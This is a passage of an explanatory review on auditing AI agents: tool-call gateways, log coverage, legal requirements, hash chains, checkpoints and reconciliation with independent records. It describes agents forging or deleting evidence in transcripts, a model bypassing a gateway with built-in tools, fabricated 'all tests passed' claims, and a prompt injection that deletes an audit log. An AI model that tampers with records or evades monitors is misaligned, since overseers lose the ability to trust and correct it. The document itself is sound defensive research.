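*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes and tests a gateway that blocks and records tool calls. The motivating example is an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to request a database query that reads the table of users and then deletes a table called audit_log.

In Aegis, a software library inside the agent's program intercepts each model response that contains a tool call, pauses the agent and sends the call to the gateway. The gateway extracts the text from the call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks and data leaks. It also checks the call against the operator's policies. The gateway lets low- and medium-risk calls through, rejects calls that violate a policy, and holds other high-risk calls for up to five minutes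 so that a person can review them. Each signed entry in the gateway's log links to the entry before it.

According to Nian and colleagues, entries in the Aegis log include the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time and the policy decision. Aegis records blocks and approvals as separate states. If the calls in the worked example had passed through Aegis, its log should therefore have contained both missing phases.

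The tests give fairly good evidence that recording at this point need not slow an agent down noticeably. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. However, Yuan and colleagues ran the gateway locally, and a gateway elsewhere on the network would add some further delay.

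Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a suite its developers assembled from documented techniques. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common database attack.

A curated suite like this one can show that a system catches the kinds of attack its developers had in mind, but not how often it would catch attacks in live use, because the 48 cases were not a random sample of the attacks that agents face. Even if they had been, catching all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The mix of cases matters too, since 22 of the 48 were database or prompt injections and only two involved sending data out, the category closest to the email case.

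The false-positive rate depends just as much on the choice of calls. The harmless calls that Yuan and colleagues list include database queries, file reads, requests to other software and text processing, but not sending email. One of Aegis's patterns looks for personal data such as email addresses and credit card numbers, which mail and payment agents handle routinely, so its false-positive rate could be much higher for those agents. Even at 1.2%, Aegis would flag about 360 harmless calls a day at the company in the earlier example, whose agents take 30,000 actions a day, of which three are wrong.

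An agent that mistakenly refunds $900 instead of $90 produces no suspicious text, so Aegis would let the refund through unless somebody had written a policy on refund amounts. Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that each look harmless. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a similar interception system with detectors for seven multi-step attacks, but its tests covered one action at a time, so they couldn't measure what those detectors contributed.

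For auditing, the larger gap is that Yuan and colleagues tested blocking, delay and false alarms but did not apply any of the four measures of the record. The claim that Aegis keeps a good record therefore rests on the description of its design. They also state that Aegis does not cover calls made outside the library it intercepts. To test the record, researchers could run agents through tasks with known steps, some of which bypass the library, and count how many steps reach the log and which fields are recorded for each.

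### Predicting gaps from code

Information that wasn't recorded can't be recovered later, so a developer needs to find gaps in the record before the agent runs. Nian and colleagues' first open problem is whether static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find these gaps. In the email case, it might show that the code calling the mail tool writes no structured log entry, or that the customer query has no place for an approval.

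To predict coverage and fidelity, a tool would have to do at least three things:

1. Find every operation through which the agent can change something outside itself.
2. Check whether every route to that operation passes through code that writes a log entry.
3. Compare the fields in that entry with the fields that the auditor will need.

Researchers have made some progress on finding the operations. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents *AgentSecGraph*, a tool that found 23,866 candidate security-sensitive operations in 65 code repositories, or about 367 per repository, in 50.8 minutes. For each operation, the tool looks for how information from the agent can reach it and for its security context. A search for logging gaps could start from the same list, but it would also need to determine what the code records about each operation.

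*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) briefly surveys other tools that analyze workflow structure, tool effects, sandboxing and privacy leaks, as well as a graph format for security audits. Going by its descriptions, none of these tools predicts which fields a log will lack.

Code alone may not show what an agent's logs will record. *AgentLens* (2026) points out that a flaw found by static analysis may never occur when the agent runs. Predictions about logs may also be wrong, because an operator may have switched off a logging call that appears in the code, or the agent may load a tool during the run that was not in the repository. Researchers could find out how much this matters by predicting the four measures for a set of agents, running the agents on tasks with known steps and comparing the results.

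Without such predictions, Nian and colleagues use security flaws as indirect evidence. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) introduced their scanner, which follows data from sources that a user or model can influence to dangerous operations such as running a command. The scanner also looks for exposed passwords and excessive permissions. On a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found ten of the flaws. Agent Audit mainly handles Python and follows data only within a single function, so it can miss flaws that span several functions.

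Agent Audit's scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 findings. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of cases, a tool function accepted input from the model without validating it. The projects included *Generative Agents*, a simulation of human behaviour, and *MLAgentBench*, a research benchmark, so the figures describe public agent code more than commercial products.

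Raw totals can include many likely false positives. In another scan, Agent Audit reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with a marketplace for skills. An automatic review classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these concerned permissions that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The researchers list 31 of the other 65 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. If the same proportion of the 617 findings were false positives, only about 59 would remain. But OpenClaw's unusual design and a newer version of the scanner probably make that comparison unreliable, and Nian and colleagues report no similar review for the six projects.

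One skill in the OpenClaw findings included a command that downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. A log might contain the command, but if the script's owner later changed or removed the script, an auditor could not tell from the log what code had run.

Security flaws are generally only a proxy for gaps in the record, so a count of them can give a reason to check how a project keeps its records but cannot replace that check. A carefully secured agent may keep no log at all. An agent whose database tool is vulnerable to injection may still log every query in full, including the malicious one, and send the entries to a server that the attacker cannot reach. Nian and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in arguing that security is a prerequisite for auditability because a system that accepts unvalidated input cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions.

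### What laws and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement is currently due to take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Many agents that send email or edit code will fall into neither group. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Logs kept only for that minimum period may no longer exist if a payment is disputed a year later.

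Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A system could record events automatically and still omit the recipient of an email.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on something more specific. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. An IETF working group adopted their draft and by 9 September 2026 had replaced it with a successor called draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The July text of the original, from IETF (2026), requires audit events to record at least the following:

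- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal or correction of access, with its cause

Zhao finds the same limitation in the successor draft's minimum fields, which include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. An entry could therefore show that a particular agent, acting for a particular employee, had permission to use the mail tool at 10:02, but not where the email went. In the worked example, a log with only these fields would contain the tool, the time and the caller but not the arguments or the result. Its fidelity would be 3/5 = 0.6 even if it covered every step.

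Leaving out the arguments makes some sense, since the requirement is for logs of authorization decisions. But the July text also requires operators to be able to reconstruct the agent's behaviour afterwards, and they cannot do that for an email, a deletion or a payment without the arguments. Zhao notes that guidance from the security organisation OWASP asks developers to log them. The IETF document creates no legal duty and is still a draft, so the working group could add the arguments to the minimum. The draft leaves the retention period to each operator's security policy.

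Recording full arguments turns the log into another store of customers' names, addresses and messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with data-protection rules that require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. They suggest selective recording and redaction but have not established which methods preserve enough for an audit. The fingerprints in Zhao's example are a partial solution because they let an auditor confirm which attachment the agent sent, even if the log doesn't contain a copy. But if nobody has kept the attachment, the auditor cannot use its fingerprint to find out what the attachment disclosed.

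## When can the log be trusted?

A log may contain every field an auditor needs and still be false. The company that runs the agent may want to hide a mistake, an attacker may want to cover their tracks, and the agents themselves may interfere with the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) draws on an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. The investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete evidence in transcripts.

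Cryptography can protect a log's integrity but not its completeness, because an action that the software never recorded leaves no entry to check. To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record of the same actions.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. Changing one character of the data produces an unrelated hash, and for a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it.

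Suppose the agent in the email case looks up a customer (entry 1), emails an outside address (entry 2) and closes the support ticket (entry 3). If H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of data, the harness calculates

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2 + h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3 + h₂)

and stores each hash beside its entry. An auditor later repeats the calculations and compares the results with the stored values.

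If a forger changes the recipient in entry 2, the h₂ that the auditor calculates will not match the stored one. The forger could also replace the stored h₂, but then h₃ would not match, because the harness calculated it from the original h₂. If the forger deletes entry 2, the auditor calculates H(entry 3 + h₁), which does not match the stored h₃.

If the harness had never written an entry for the email, it would have calculated the ticket entry's hash as H(entry 3 + h₁) from the start. The auditor would get the same value, and the chain would verify. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the harness would have given the ticket entry the number 2.

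A plain chain has two other weaknesses. The first is that no later entry exists to expose a change to the last one. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain alone caught the tampering at every position but the last. More generally, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, cutting any number of entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The second weakness is that anybody who can overwrite the whole log can change entry 2 and recalculate h₂ and h₃ so that everything matches.

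### Keys, signatures, Merkle roots and checkpoints

A keyed hash makes a log harder to rewrite, because each hash is calculated with a secret key and somebody without the key cannot produce valid ones. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, each repeated 100 times on logs of ten entries, and verification detected all 500 attempts. In the most elaborate kind, the attacker forged the first entry and updated the second to match it. But the attacker never had the key, and none of the five methods cut entries off the end, so the results don't cover an operator who holds the key or a log that stops early.

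Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. With digital signatures, the logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. An outside auditor can therefore verify the log without asking the operator to do it, and the operator cannot easily deny having written an entry. However, whoever holds the private key can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

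A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a + b) + H(c + d)). To prove that the third entry belongs to the batch, the operator supplies that entry, d and H(a + b), and the auditor recalculates the root. In a batch of 100 entries, the proof takes seven hashes. The root needs separate protection, because anyone able to replace it could build a new tree from altered entries.

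The operator can provide that protection by giving another party a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash or root, ideally with the number of entries so far. If the operator later rewrites or shortens the part of the log that the checkpoint covers, the hash or the count will no longer match. The operator can still change entries written since the last checkpoint without being detected, so frequent checkpoints protect more of the log.

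Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a scale of integrity strength:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: the system does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry invalidates the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: the system signs entries or batches, so a third party can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

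Aegis, which signs and links its entries, reaches level 3. Most agent software is far below that. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 had no such log. Language models read the code and gave the verdicts, but a model from a second company agreed with 15 of the 16.

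The scale leaves out checkpoints, which matter a great deal when the operator is the suspect. A level 3 log whose operator holds the only key may be easier to falsify than a level 2 log whose latest hash goes to an outside auditor every hour. The scale also measures only integrity, so a log can reach the top level with half of the agent's emails missing.

### Two histories with the same signed log

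Zhao proves that stronger protection of the same entries cannot close this gap. The proof compares two possible histories, or worlds, of one agent over the same period.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | A and B, both with approval | A and B with approval, and C without |
| Emails in the signed log | A and B | A and B |
| "Every email had approval" | True | False |
| "The log contains every email" | True | False |

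The entries, signatures and hash chain are identical in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Each claim is true in World 1 and false in World 2, so the only safe verdict is that the claim is undecidable. A checkpoint held by another party doesn't change this, because the operator calculated it from a log that never contained email C.

Zhao states the theorem for claims that every action met a policy, such as the first claim in the table, but the same argument works for the second. The model makes three assumptions:

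1. The agent and its operators are the audited party. They keep the log themselves, possibly with signatures, and can leave out actions but never invent them.
2. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot change that record.
3. A further action that breaks the policy could have taken place without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

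The proof depends mostly on the third assumption. If every email must pass through the gateway, and the auditor has the gateway's complete log, email C would appear there and the auditor could tell the two worlds apart. The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, but the proof for missing actions doesn't depend on it.

Zhao's result is close to common sense, and it is easy to read too much into it. Zhao requires a decision rule that never gives a wrong verdict, whereas a financial auditor usually works to a lower standard, and the model leaves out sampling and materiality. A signed log from well-tested software is still some evidence that nothing is missing. The theorem shows only that the signatures add nothing to that evidence. To be confident that the log is complete, an auditor has to rely on what they know about the software and the routes an action could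 take.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, describes a wrapper that signs a receipt for each tool call, and claims that an agent therefore cannot perform an undetected operation. That follows only if every call goes through the wrapper, which signatures cannot ensure. By contrast, *Actions with Receipts* (2026) acknowledges that its scheme depends on trusting the software that runs the agent and logs what it observes.

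A gateway's log misses actions that an agent takes with other tools. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested an authorisation gateway with two agent runtimes that still had their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala's stronger remedies are to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and to keep passwords and tokens on the gateway so that other tools have no credentials to use. Both would also make the gateway's log more complete.

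### Reconciling the log with an independent record

An independent record comes from a party or component that the agent and its harness do not control. The auditor compares it with the agent's log in both directions. For email, they check that each log entry matches a delivery in the mail gateway's record, because an entry without one may describe something that never happened. They also check that each delivery matches a log entry, because a delivery without one is an omission from the log. Financial auditors already test a company's books this way, to establish that recorded transactions took place and that none are missing.

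Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A company's signed agent log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments for March, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two records reveals the extra email but not who sent it. To help identify the sender, the gateway would have to record which program connected to it, which takes one more field.

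Even with more fields, the comparison would also miss an email that bypasses both the harness's log and the gateway, because the two records would still match.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026) similarly concludes that an auditor can detect omissions from an evaluation of an agent only by comparing it with a list that somebody committed to separately. For example, a company could publish a list of 100 planned test runs, and an auditor would notice if its report covered only 97. This method suits tests better than live use, since nobody can list in advance the emails an agent will send next month.

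### The experiment with 28 false records

When no independent record exists, as with many deletions on the principal's own disk, someone has to build one. Dai and colleagues built one for coding agents, and Zhao cites their experiment as evidence that a hash chain does not make a log true.

The experiment used aider, an open-source coding assistant, on 14 programming tasks. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and then modified the function that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, the modified function left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, with the claim that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had all passed.

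Meanwhile, software outside aider kept a separate log at two points that a harness cannot easily avoid. A proxy recorded every message between the harness and the model, and another component recorded every process that started and every file that changed. One check looked for material in the outside log that was missing from aider's record, and another looked for the reverse.

Aider's hash chain verified in all 28 runs with false records, so it detected none of them. Using the outside log, the first check found all 14 omissions and the second found all 14 fabrications. Neither check raised an alarm on 28 unmodified aider runs.

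The chain scored zero because it covers whatever the harness writes, so the result illustrates Zhao's theorem more than it tests it. The outside log's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests.

The later tests are more informative. The researchers fixed every rule for comparing the records in advance, then used a different company's model to run each of the 14 tasks twice on each of three harnesses, for 84 runs. They then altered one item in each of 66 records. The checks found 64 of the alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 originals. In an earlier test on 115 altered records in five formats, the checks found 109 of the alterations. The number of false alarms in that test depended on a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds. With the exemptions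 the researchers had named in advance, the checks flagged 37 of the 115 originals. After the researchers saw the records and added more exemptions, the checks flagged only one.

Careful reading was a poor substitute. On another set of 115 altered records, the model that best distinguished altered from unaltered copies detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three human readers detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

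Perhaps the most useful finding, made by accident, was that logs can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps of this kind appeared in 19 of 28 runs with unmodified software, with no sign in the records that anything was missing.

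Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by giving a model the comparison rules and asking it to add false statements that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. After a one-line fix, the checks caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but they also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

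In the hardest case, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the message log, so the log contained the same false result the model received. The process log still showed the failure in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change, because the test program had ended with an error code.

The method assumes that whoever operates the outside log is honest. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the log. In the early runs, the harnesses held a database password that would have let them add entries to the outside log. None used it, and for the 84 later runs the researchers separated the accounts and blocked every network route except the proxy.

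The tasks all involved programming and lasted at most seven minutes, so the results don't extend directly to email or payments. An outside log of this kind would show that the model asked to send an email and which program ran, but not whether the mail server delivered the email, so an auditor would still need the mail gateway's record.

### Does a checkpoint need a blockchain?

Bindschaedler and colleagues store their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite. Their prototype, Agent Flight Recorder, groups events into batches and calculates a Merkle root M for each. It then combines this with the previous batch's result:

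Rₜ = H(Mₜ + Rₜ₋₁)

Only R, a 32-byte value, and a reference to the previous value go onto the blockchain. Each R depends on the one before it, so an auditor would notice if a whole batch disappeared.

The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing a batch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. With batches of 100, storing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of events would be waiting for a checkpoint at any time.

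The events were mostly synthetic, and the detection tests gave the verifier the original checkpoints to compare against. Under those conditions, the full system caught every edit, deletion and reordering. It also caught forks, where an operator shows different people two versions of a log, each valid by itself. None of the configurations without the blockchain detected a fork.

The log is explicitly not designed to be complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, or the operator suppresses an event before the batch closes, the log alone will not reveal it. Entries written after an attacker has taken full control of the machine can't be trusted either. The paper suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove which code is running, so that a verifier could check that the operator had not disabled the recording. The paper does not implement this, and a stolen hardware key could still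 defeat it.

An outside auditor can detect a rewritten log without a blockchain if the company sends them its latest hash every hour. A fork can also be detected if everybody compares their version with the copy held by one party. Brömme accepts that a timestamping service or a public transparency log could also work, under different trust assumptions. Dai and colleagues used a public timestamping service for their outside log.

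A blockchain gives the parties a place to check the log that they did not have to agree on beforehand and that survives if the operator goes out of business. This could matter to the recipient in the email case, who may never have dealt with the company and may not trust an auditor it chose. The recipient still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, and somebody has to have kept the log entries, since an email cannot be recovered from a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say that simpler methods suffice for internal audits and may be better where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not measure any of the alternatives, so there is little evidence that the blockchain is worth its extra complexity in ordinary use.

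Wherever the checkpoint is stored, it proves only that the data existed in that form by a certain time. Brömme notes that compromised logging software could discard the real message and create a valid checkpoint for a harmless substitute.

### Personal data in a log that nobody can edit

A log with full arguments holds personal data. Data-protection law may require the company to delete it later, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. The usual solution is to store the content outside the chain and put only its hash inside.

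The hash commits the company to the content without revealing it. Any email the company produces later must match the original exactly, so the software needs fixed rules for details such as field order and date format. With hashes alone, the auditor cannot read the content or search it, for example to find every email that mentions a certain customer.

Hashes of short or predictable values offer little privacy. Someone who wanted to know the size of a refund could hash all 100,000 amounts from one cent to $1,000 and see which one matched. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, if the company stores the random value with the content and deletes both together.

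Selective disclosure lets an auditor read some entries but not others. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key. It derives the event keys from a batch key, and the batch keys from one master secret. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, and can check that each decrypted event matches its hash in the log. The auditor depends on the operator to hand over the keys, and has to choose the events using only the fields that remain readable, such as the tool's name and the time. The auditor could therefore easily miss a violation in an event that looks routine. If a court orders the company to disclose a batch key, whoever receives it can read every event in that batch.

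A log can delete the content of old entries and still be verifiable. Kodathala's gateway keeps its log on a separate machine from the agent and encrypts the content of each entry. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, the hashes and the decision to allow or deny the call, and it adds an entry recording the erasure. The hash chain can still be verified because its hashes never covered the encrypted content directly. Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the term more often means destroying the encryption key, which also makes forgotten backup copies unreadable.

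Deleting keys can also erase too much or too little. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one event's key leaves the event readable to anyone with the batch key, who can derive the deleted key again. Destroying the batch key makes every event in the batch unreadable unless the company first re-encrypts the ones it wants to keep. Under the formula that Bindschaedler and colleagues give, the master secret could regenerate the batch key, so the company would have to deal with that secret too. They leave open whether this kind of erasure satisfies European data-protection law. The answer may depend on how easily the remaining fields identify somebody.

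After either kind of erasure, an auditor can still establish that the agent called the mail tool at a certain time and that the gateway allowed the call. The auditor cannot tell whether the email's content broke a rule unless someone else kept a copy. The recipient probably did, and the auditor could use the hash that remains in the log to confirm that the copy is genuine.

Independent records add to the privacy problem because they store the same data in a second place. The outside log in Dai and colleagues' experiment held the full text of every exchange with the model and took up at least as much space as the records it was used to check. Zhao recommends that an independent record keep only the fields needed to check whether a rule was followed, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For a rule about approved recipients and attachments, those fields might be the recipient's address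 and the attachment's hash, but checking a complaint that an email revealed too much would require its text.

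## Can the record show whether a rule was broken?

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every refund over $500. Its unaltered log holds the amount, payee and time of every refund, but no approvals. An auditor can list the refunds over $500 but can't tell whether any broke the rule. Whether an auditor can tell depends on which fields the log holds and how the company worded the rule. For claims about many actions, it also depends on who wrote each record.

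### Rules a machine can check

Structural policies are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Besides rules about single actions, Nian and colleagues include rules about the order of several steps, such as a ban on contacting an outside service after reading a certain class of data unless the agent has cleaned the data first.

Checking a structural policy has three possible outcomes. For example, a rule might require a manager to approve a $700 refund beforehand. If the log entry names a manager who did so, the refund complies. If the approval field reads "none", the refund violates the rule. If the log has no approval field, the rule is undecidable for that refund, because the log doesn't show whether a manager approved it.

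Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every relevant log entry. An entry is relevant if it records a step that could help decide the rule, including an approval step. More entries in the same format would not supply the missing field, so the rule stays undecidable whether the log covers ten refunds or a million.

By the paper's own account, this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "required" means. Compound rules are better split into separate rules before applying it. For example, if a rule requires approval and also caps refunds at $1,000, a $5,000 refund breaks it whether or not anyone approved it. The converse of the result does not hold. If the log contains the approval for Monday's refund but not for Tuesday's, the approval field is in *K*, but whether Tuesday's refund broke the rule is still undecidable.

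Developers should list the required fields before the agent runs. They could then compare the list with the log's format to find the undecidable rules. Sterling does something similar when deriving invariants, by listing the parts of the system's state that each rule refers to.

Nian and colleagues measure the problem with the structural policy decidability rate, the number of decidable rules divided by the number of rules. Suppose the refund agent has four rules:

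| Rule | What the check needs | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the support agent may issue refunds | Caller | Yes |
| No refund may exceed $1,000 | Amount | Yes |
| Refunds go only to the account that paid | Payee and original payer | Yes |
| A manager must approve refunds over $500 | Amount and approval | Approval missing |

Three of the four are decidable, so the rate is 3/4 = 0.75. The rate gives every rule the same weight, although the approval rule may matter most in a dispute. It is also easy to inflate. If the company added 16 trivial rules that are decidable from the existing fields, the rate would rise to 19/20 = 0.95 with no change to the log. A company with no rules scores 1 by convention. A list of the undecidable rules would give an auditor more information than the rate.

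### From one action to a claim about many

Companies usually make claims about everything an agent does, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

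The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet the requirements on Zhao's list, and an auditor can tell this without opening a log. Zhao adapted the list from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which auditors check, before accepting certain engagements, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Fixing all four elements in advance also prevents either side from choosing the period or policy interpretation that gives the result it wants.

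An auditor can find a claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. Because the claim covers every case, one exception contradicts it. The auditor has to establish that the action happened and that it broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the approval may have existed and been lost.

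Supporting the claim that every email was approved takes much more evidence than refuting it. If the agent sent 400 emails, the auditor needs to find approvals for all 400. If the agent could have sent another email that none of the records captured, the auditor also needs evidence that the records are complete, usually from an independent record.

A company could instead make a weaker claim, such as that a person approves at least 99% of external emails. One unapproved email would not contradict that claim, but the auditor would still need a reliable count of the emails.

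### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor could check a more specific version of this claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate program called an authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

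| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows email to any domain | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For one email, the server's log holds a user's approval of the recipient and attachment, and the gateway's log shows their delivery four seconds later | This email met P-7, but the claim needs a match for every other delivery |
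| C | For an email to a press address, the agent's log holds a confirmation from its chat interface, and the server's complete log holds no grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable |

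The configuration in state A shows that the agent could have emailed anyone, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. It can't show which emails the agent sent.

States C and D differ mainly in the server's log. Neither email has a surviving grant, but in state C the log is complete, so the auditor can conclude that no grant existed. In state D a grant may have been lost with the log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

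That is logically sound, but it gives the firm an incentive to lose logs, since a missing log can turn a violation into an undecidable case. Zhao does not settle who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A customer could deal with this in a contract, for example by making the loss of a required log a breach in itself.

In state E, the fourth email is undecidable because a person may have used the agent's account.

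No agent ran in this case, and Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test is to plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

### Why a confirmation is not a grant

In state C, someone using an employee's account apparently clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. This does not count as approval under P-7, for two reasons.

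First, the agent's own interface logged the confirmation, so the record comes from the software being audited. Zhao again compares two possible histories with identical records, and proves that an auditor can't support a claim that depends on a person having approved each email if no independent record contains that approval.

The second is what the approval covers. If the agent replaced a harmless summary with a confidential file after the employee clicked to approve, the confirmation in the log would look the same. A grant contains the hash of the summary, so it would not match the hash of the file the gateway delivered. A grant that omitted the recipient or the attachment would lose this advantage.

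Under the IETF's draft standard for agent identity, local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft leaves each organisation to decide which actions need approval, so the violation in state C is of P-7, not of the draft.

It may not violate what the firm originally said, either. Zhao describes the rewritten claim as narrower, since it excludes emails without attachments and allows batch approval. But it is also stricter, because confirmations in the chat window don't count. The employee may have read the press email carefully and approved it, in which case the original claim, "a person approves every external email", was true of that email. An auditor who reports that the claim was contradicted should therefore publish the rewritten version with the verdict.

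Neither record shows what the person understood. An employee who sees 50 requests a day may approve them all without reading them, and the grants would still be valid. Zhao suggests asking people to approve limited batches, partly because constant requests may encourage them to approve without reading, but people might also pay less attention to each document in a batch. The case offers no evidence on whether batches or individual requests work better.

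### The Auditability Card

An outsider needs to know what records a system keeps before they can tell which claims about it are checkable. Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish this information on an Auditability Card. It has one question for each of their five conditions and a sixth about what happens when the logs fail. They partly filled in a card for Aegis, their group's firewall for tool calls:

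| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their full arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can a machine check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
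| What responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and the session, with only part of the chain above them |
| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery, so the auditor depends on outside evidence |

The example card is accurate, but it leaves out the important fact that Aegis misses calls made outside the library it intercepts. Its answer about policies is also too general for a buyer to work out which of their own rules would be decidable. The card has no question about who writes each record, although that information is essential to Zhao's method.

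Nian and colleagues want research papers, benchmarks and skill marketplaces to require the card, and agent frameworks to generate part of it automatically. So far, the only known uses are their own example and Zhao's worksheet for the March claim. The worksheet comes from the same research group and takes some of its entries from the card.

A separate proposal, *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025), describes a machine-readable file that accompanies an agent and specifies what the agent may do, what it must not do, and what evidence it has to keep. The two proposals would fit together fairly well, since comparing the rules in one with the recorded fields in the other would show which rules cannot be checked from the record.

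### Rules about meaning

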